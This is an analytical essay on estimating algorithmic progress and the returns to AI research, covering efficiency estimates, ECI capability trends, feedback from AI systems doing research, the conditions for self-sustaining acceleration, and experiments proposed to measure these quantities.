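It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. If laboratories with more chips also have better methods, comparing models from the same year exaggerates the benefit of compute and attributes too little of the improvement over time to methods. If smaller laboratories instead make up for a lack of chips with better methods, the error goes the other way.

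Secrecy about training compute also makes it hard to separate compute growth from efficiency gains in recent years. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At 6.5 points per log unit, that equals the effect of multiplying training compute by 8.6 each year with unchanged methods. Efficiency therefore grew 1.9-fold a year if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with its history since 2010, and 8.6-fold a year if training compute did not grow. According to the essay, capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which favours an efficiency figure towards the top of this range.

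### Why the estimates differ

Most estimates come from comparing published models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports its own experiments with old and new designs. The table combines figures that Epoch AI's essay and Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Estimate | Covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
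| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, from the ECI framework | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's essay, best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | not given |

Cunningham and colleagues quote Whitfill and colleagues' estimate as 3.5-fold for the whole training process, while the essay lists it as 3-fold, mostly for pretraining. The difference is trivial compared with an interval from 2 to 40.

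Part of the spread comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded it. The essay's 10-fold guess includes it, but developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

Better data is another source of disagreement. Patel and Han combined a typical model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public dataset from each year, then trained small models on the combinations. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times per year. Design alone contributed 1.24 times per year. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful data selection. Still, a study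 that counts only researchers who invent new designs would leave out the people behind most of this gain.

Some apparent efficiency gains shift compute to another model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The essay's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. An analyst who leaves out the teacher's training compute records an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold.

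Sparse data can produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If we treated this as a trend, training efficiency would be improving fivefold a month, or almost 250 million-fold a year. But the two companies' methods may have differed in quality all along.

### Gains that grow with scale

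Gundlach and colleagues found that the proportion of compute a better method saves can depend on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a training budget of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that budget. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, close to the largest runs of the period by their measure, the combined gain from the transformer and later changes exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

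This makes it unclear how much of the gain comes from ideas and how much from compute. The two measured points imply that the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold in a year without any new inventions, efficiency measured against the LSTM would still rise almost 1.9-fold. An analyst would record this as rapid algorithmic progress, even though it came entirely from using an old idea at a larger scale.

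Estimates of the returns to research, r, depend heavily on how much progress is attributed to research rather than computing power. With Ho and Whitfill's figure for effort, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 0.95. Removing a 1.9-fold gain from scale lowers r to 0.41, while a tenfold yearly gain in place of the threefold one raises it to 2.0. These are rough illustrations, but they show that the treatment of compute can matter more than any refinement in counting researchers.

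The evidence for scale dependence also has weak points. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure relies on extrapolating the pattern by five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues found that versions of their equation in which p and q changed over time predicted held-out data about as well as the version with constant values, so their data can't settle whether scale dependence exists.

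In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that some methods help more at larger scales but thinks they barely distort the figures that AI companies use internally. Companies probably measure their progress every few months. If they compare this quarter's methods with last quarter's at about the same scale, the growing advantage of an old idea barely affects the result. The distortion is largest in comparisons over long periods with obsolete designs. The argument is sensible, but outsiders would need the companies' data to check it.

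### Whether compute can replace researchers

How much a laboratory gains from hiring also depends on how easily it can substitute chips for people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to pay. If the elasticity is zero, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, and doubling the staff without new chips adds nothing. If it is 2 and compute makes up 67% of costs, the same doubling raises research effort by about 29%.

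Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive, partly because the data are poor and partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as frontier models do.

Suppose the price of a unit of compute halves relative to pay, and a laboratory responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. That implies an elasticity of 2. But suppose frontier models also now take four times as much compute to train, and only experiments at a proportional scale are informative. Each useful experiment then needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much. The laboratory runs the same number of useful experiments per researcher despite the higher cost, so the same purchases now imply an elasticity of zero.

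Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective but would address the question more directly than prices do.

### Recent changes of pace

The ECI trend of 14 points a year reflects an earlier acceleration. The slope roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared, according to nostalgebraist in the LessWrong comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend and 5 points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Five points is a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year, so these scores alone are weak evidence of another change in slope.

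Epoch AI points out that several things changed within a few months in 2024. Developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. They also let models write out their reasoning and use more compute per answer. Scores on WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate. Some of the acceleration on other benchmarks may therefore come from compute used for answering, which is neither training compute nor research effort.

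Pretraining loss excludes these later stages, and its improvement accelerated at a different time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain date the acceleration to February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times as fast as before.

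Under a power law, if efficiency and training compute together had been doubling each year while loss fell slowly, they would have to grow at least 128-fold (2^7) a year for loss to fall seven times as fast. A one-off catch-up in scale explains such a pace more easily than a lasting sevenfold improvement in research. The faster fall could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores, but doubts that the shape of the curve is an illusion.

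The two measures also diverge over the preceding years. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although capabilities improved a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies models with downloadable weights and estimates that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the best scores do, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

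In December 2026 METR offered a preliminary hypothesis about why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while capability indices do not. It suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model with much better pretraining but less skill at long reasoning might gain little on the index (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The day before METR's note, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A second laboratory is valuable for a study of research effort because its spending and staffing changed on different dates.

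### Can anyone date the breaks to an earlier rise in inputs?

A rise in effort or compute can explain a break only if it came early enough. The largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, according to gw. If OpenAI released a model in March 2026 after a four-month run, training began by about November 2025, and its researchers had settled most of the design before then. So if a break starts with that model, its causes must date mostly from 2025 or earlier.

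This rules out some explanations for the start of the break. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Most of that growth came too late to influence a pretraining run that began in 2025, though it could have affected models later in 2026. The backlog of research that gw describes fits the dates better. A large delivery of chips in 2025 might too, and the public record isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

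Comparing when progress sped up at different laboratories offers a better test. nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models had a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. A cause shared by the whole industry should have affected both companies at about the same time. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted a year after OpenAI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's assessment of Anthropic instead concludes that AI systems doing research probably account for most of the acceleration. It estimates that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw confidential evidence that nostalgebraist did not,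 but its readers can't check how well that evidence rules out nostalgebraist's explanation.

The shape of a break in the trend may help identify its cause. A single increase in training compute should raise the level once and leave the slope unchanged, whereas more research should also steepen the slope for a time. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. If there was both a jump and a steeper slope, some of the doubling could come from the larger models and some from faster research.

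The price of compute is another partial check. If better methods make each chip more valuable faster than manufacturers add supply, prices should rise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd saw signs that prices might be rising in 2026. Higher customer demand would also raise prices, so a price increase can't show that research has sped up.

Analysts also tend to choose the date of a break after looking at the data, which makes breaks look more convincing than they are. Ho and colleagues tested five dates, the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced acceleration, and they did not regard that as strong evidence. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five tests is up to 25%. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and Cotra and Denain left its internal model out of their fit. The steeper slope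 depends mainly on the models released in 2026.

There is little evidence on the full delay between buying chips and releasing a model. Training takes three to four months, but a company first has to receive the chips, install them and test its methods, and afterwards complete post-training and safety tests. The chips may contribute to experiments well before any released model benefits from them, so the delay before compute affects scores can be quite different for experiments than for training.

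The faster compute grows, the larger the resulting error. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips. At that rate, matching a model to the chips available four months after its training began overstates its compute by about 49%, and a delay of a year overstates it 3.3-fold. The overstatement affects the estimated response only when growth suddenly speeds up or slows down, because under steady growth it is the same for every model. Analysts most need those periods of changing growth to separate compute from research effort.

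## Research effort at frontier laboratories when AI does part of the research

In the growth equation, a laboratory increases research effort by hiring people or adding chips. AI systems now do part of the research, so effort also rises when the models improve. Better models then help to produce still better ones, and because of this feedback loop, the long-run response to extra effort can be far larger than would be expected from the returns to research alone.

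### How gains feed back into effort

Suppose the returns to research, r, are 1, and each 1% gain in efficiency improves AI systems enough to raise total research effort by 0.56%. If new staff raise efficiency by 1% in the long run, the better models add 0.56% to effort, which eventually raises efficiency by another 0.56%. That gain adds 0.32%, and so on. The total is about 2.3%. In general:

long-run response = r / (1 − r × f)

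Here f is the percentage rise in effort caused by a 1% rise in efficiency. The table repeats the earlier example, in which λ and β are both 0.5 and the effort a laboratory buys suddenly doubles. It shows the technology level relative to its level without the doubling.

| Years after the doubling | No feedback | f = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 3.33 |
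| 5 | 1.87 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 4.80 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 4.89 |

Feedback makes the laboratory's final gain almost four times as large, but a smaller share of that gain comes in the first two years (43%, compared with 53% without feedback).

If r × f reaches 1, the total has no limit. Above 1, growth speeds up even if the laboratory stops buying more of anything, though it can still be slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity. If each round of feedback takes six months and adds 10% more than the round before, the gain per round doubles only every 3.6 years, which would at first be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

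### The threshold of 15% per ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three elasticities that outsiders can try to estimate. Self-sustaining acceleration requires:

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the ECI. Because the index behaves like a logarithm, they measure how strongly effort responds to capability as the rise in log effort per ECI point.

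| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1 | Efficiency, staff and chips all growing about threefold a year |
| ECI points per log unit of efficiency | 6.5 | The slope of ECI scores against training compute |
| Rise in log effort per point that the condition requires | 0.154 | 1 / (1 × 6.5) |
| Estimated rise per point | 0.087 | A reported fourfold productivity gain over 16 points |

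The threshold is roughly 15% more research effort per ECI point, and the estimated increase is about 9%. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) a score of 155.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) a score of 156.2. To meet the threshold, that improvement would have had to raise OpenAI's research effort by nearly 20%.

The estimate of 9% per point uses February 2025 as its baseline, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain over 16 points. But the survey was published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the gain does not correspond exactly to the 16 points.

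Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR cites another survey with a gain of about twofold, which would give 0.043 per point, and notes that both surveys come with strong cautions. Staff productivity is also only one part of research effort. If human work accounts for a third of research costs, making it four times as productive raises total effort by 59%, which would give 0.029 per point. Each of these corrections lowers an estimate that was already below the threshold.

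Averaging over the whole period has the opposite effect. If AI added nothing during the first 8 points and the entire fourfold gain came during the last 8, the recent rate would be 0.173 per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Some evidence besides surveys suggests that AI's contribution has grown. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that collaborators on OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. But merged code may do little to improve algorithms.

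The threshold depends on r. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, the estimated 9% per point would just meet the threshold. Published estimates of r vary by more than that. The figure of 6.5 also assumes that better algorithms raise capability the same way more training compute does, which may not hold if some algorithms help mainly at large scale.

We can also estimate this elasticity from spending. It equals the share of research costs that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a parameter for how much model quality matters relative to the number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues put this parameter at 0.15 to 0.3, based on work from 2023. At 0.3, a laboratory would reach the threshold by spending 51% of its research budget on running AI researchers. At 0.15, even spending 100% would fall slightly short. They found no data on what laboratories spend.

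### Returns of about 1

Tadepalli asks whether past progress has been fast enough for the loop to sustain itself in the long run if the numbers of chips and people stay fixed. In this model, research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do. AI systems can improve in what Tadepalli calls capability, by taking over more tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work per chip on tasks they already perform.

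Progress has to be fast enough both in the share of tasks AI can do and in how efficiently it does them. If AI can do half of all tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output at most 5.9-fold under Tadepalli's central assumptions, because people must still do the other half. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

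Tadepalli uses the growth-ratio method to estimate one return for efficiency and one for capability, both of which must exceed 1 for acceleration to be self-sustaining. Efficiency has grown by 0.92 log points a year and research staff by 0.86, so the efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

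The efficiency figure of 0.92 is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to a growth estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the fall in computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The rest is split equally among estimates of 0.99 for pretraining, 0.92 for computer vision and 0.09 for improvements that work equally well at any scale. Dropping the 0.09 estimate raises the return to about 1.24. Keeping it but counting experimental compute as part of research effort raises effort growth to 1.15 and lowers the return to 0.80. Both choices are defensible, so the return could be above or below 1.

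Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The 60% figure is based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, and only 15 of the tasks used took people more than four hours. Using every task longer than one hour lowers that figure to about 30% and the capability return to about 1.4. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli concludes that it is more likely to be the bottleneck.

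Forethought's earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is more optimistic. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, with a best guess for r of 1 to 4. Forethought starts from estimates such as Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision, then allows up to a doubling for gains from post-training and similar methods, and up to another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. The upper part of the range therefore rests largely on judgement. Because past software progress took place while computing power was growing, Forethought lowers its best guess for fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2, a range close to Tadepalli's interval for efficiency.

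A toy model in the same work shows why an r of 1 is the dividing line once AI does all the research. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (six, then 18), r is about 0.6, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

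Progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. If the first doubling of software takes one month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

The results of Tadepalli and of Cunningham and colleagues are less contradictory than they look because they describe different stages of automation. The 9% per point describes how much AI has recently added to research, while people still did most of it. An efficiency return of 1.07 describes where growth would head after AI had taken over nearly all the tasks. The feedback loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough later.

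### When effort has just surged

The growth ratio is reliable only when growth has settled at a steady rate, which is doubtful given the acceleration that Epoch AI found and the arrival of large numbers of AI agents. Tadepalli also had to combine staff figures that mostly start in late 2022 with a main efficiency estimate that covers April 2024 to November 2025.

Suppose the true r is 1, λ and β are both 0.5, and effort and efficiency have each long grown by 0.86 log points a year. AI agents then raise the growth of effort to 2 log points a year, while staff numbers keep growing by 0.86. New research takes six months to affect the efficiency of finished models.

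| Year of the surge | Growth of effort | Growth of efficiency | Estimated r, all effort | Estimated r, staff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 0.84 | 1.96 |

The true value of r is 1 throughout. An analyst who measures all effort in the first year would estimate it at 0.46 and conclude that returns are far too low for self-sustaining acceleration, while one who counts only staff in the third year would estimate nearly 2 and conclude the opposite. Even without the six-month delay, the first-year estimate would be only 0.55.

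Under the growth equation, if research takes effect immediately, the size of the error is:

growth ratio = r − (yearly change in log growth rate) / (β × growth of effort)

Correcting the error therefore requires β, which two average growth rates can't provide.

The error could be large now. If the 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute took them from 0.2% to 20% of research costs, that alone would have raised effort by roughly 60%. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their estimate of r because they don't know the agents' share of costs. They list measuring returns when growth isn't steady as future work.

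### Limits on a fast response

Even a large rise in effort may take time to show up in benchmark scores, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. If a project needs ten experiments of three days each, each depending on the result of the last, it takes a month however many researchers work on it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the standard growth equation has no such limit. With a constant λ, the equation implies that a laboratory could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers at once.

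Trammell proposes that useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for dividing and coordinating the work. Examples of this coordination technology include simulators that allow parallel testing and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If coordination technology improves as fast as research inputs grow, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

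AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how much work laboratories can do in parallel, but expects that there will still be a limit. Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so a thousand of them may duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people would.

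Training time is another limit, because frontier models need months of pretraining. Forethought thinks this would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, since laboratories can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable.

Experimental compute may be harder to work around. If it makes up two-thirds of research costs and stays fixed, then under the cost-share formula a tenfold increase in AI labour raises effort only about 2.2-fold. The increase would be smaller still if researchers and chips were useful only in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu's estimates did not settle whether they are. Forethought counters that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and that small experiments can often stand in for large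 ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

AI systems may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold, and further improvements to that process can never more than double the original efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. On a chart of benchmark scores, it would look like a temporary acceleration, even if effort kept rising.

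In METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human work fell much more slowly. This early evidence on agents comes from a single run, so it is suggestive at best.

### How well AI chooses experiments

If compute is scarce, a researcher can partly make up for it by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The AI system under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results. A second system, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under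 the same limits, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. A system that matches an expert's result with half the computing time scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

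Final results, measured after 40 hours, improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Newer models do reach a given result far sooner, so a laboratory that used them might see a large short-run response but a much smaller change in what a project eventually achieves.

The problems are also easier than frontier research in some ways, since their scoring is quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half or slightly more, although neither drop was statistically significant. They also classified 540 final submissions by originality and found none with a newly invented component. The human submissions had none either, so the problems may not reward invention within 40 hours.

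Giving a model more time to think between experiments may help. With more time, Claude Opus 5.0 became 1.38 times as compute-efficient at 53% higher total cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement.

Since December 2025 the multiplier on experimental compute has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, so each point adds about 0.151 to its natural logarithm. To get the effect on total effort, Jaffe and Sherburn multiply this by the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. If the 0.087 from staff surveys doesn't already include gains from better choices of experiments, the two effects together would reach the 15% threshold once that share was about 45%. If it does, the calculation counts some gains twice.

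Jaffe and Sherburn also calculate that a fully automated laboratory would pass the threshold for most plausible values of the model-quality parameter. A laboratory that still spent a third of its research budget on people would pass it only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations because they assume that a skill measured on one chip improves just as fast in frontier research.

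### Experiments that could measure the returns directly

Controlled experiments could avoid many of these assumptions. Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, to increasingly large groups of AI agents and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The groups would all start from the same technology level, so differences between them could not come from ideas getting harder to find. If 10 agents improved training speed by 5% in a week and 100 agents improved it by 10%, λ would be about 0.3. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether that software changes the limit on parallel work.

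A simple extension could estimate β by starting the same number of agents from a version of NanoGPT that was already twice as fast. If they made progress 29% more slowly, β would be about 0.5. The estimate would apply only to small models and to the kinds of improvement that agents can find.

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring how well labour and experimental compute substitute for each other by giving research teams random amounts of both. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising only compute. Using AI agents instead of people could make the experiment cheaper, but the result would then describe agents rather than human researchers.

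Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers become with more capable models. A laboratory could assign teams at random to models 5 ECI points apart. Teams with the better model would need to be about 2.2 times as productive to meet the threshold, but would be about 1.5 times as productive at the estimated 9% per point. A moderately sized trial could detect that difference if the laboratory could measure research output well. The trial would need to last months to capture what other researchers build on each team's results.
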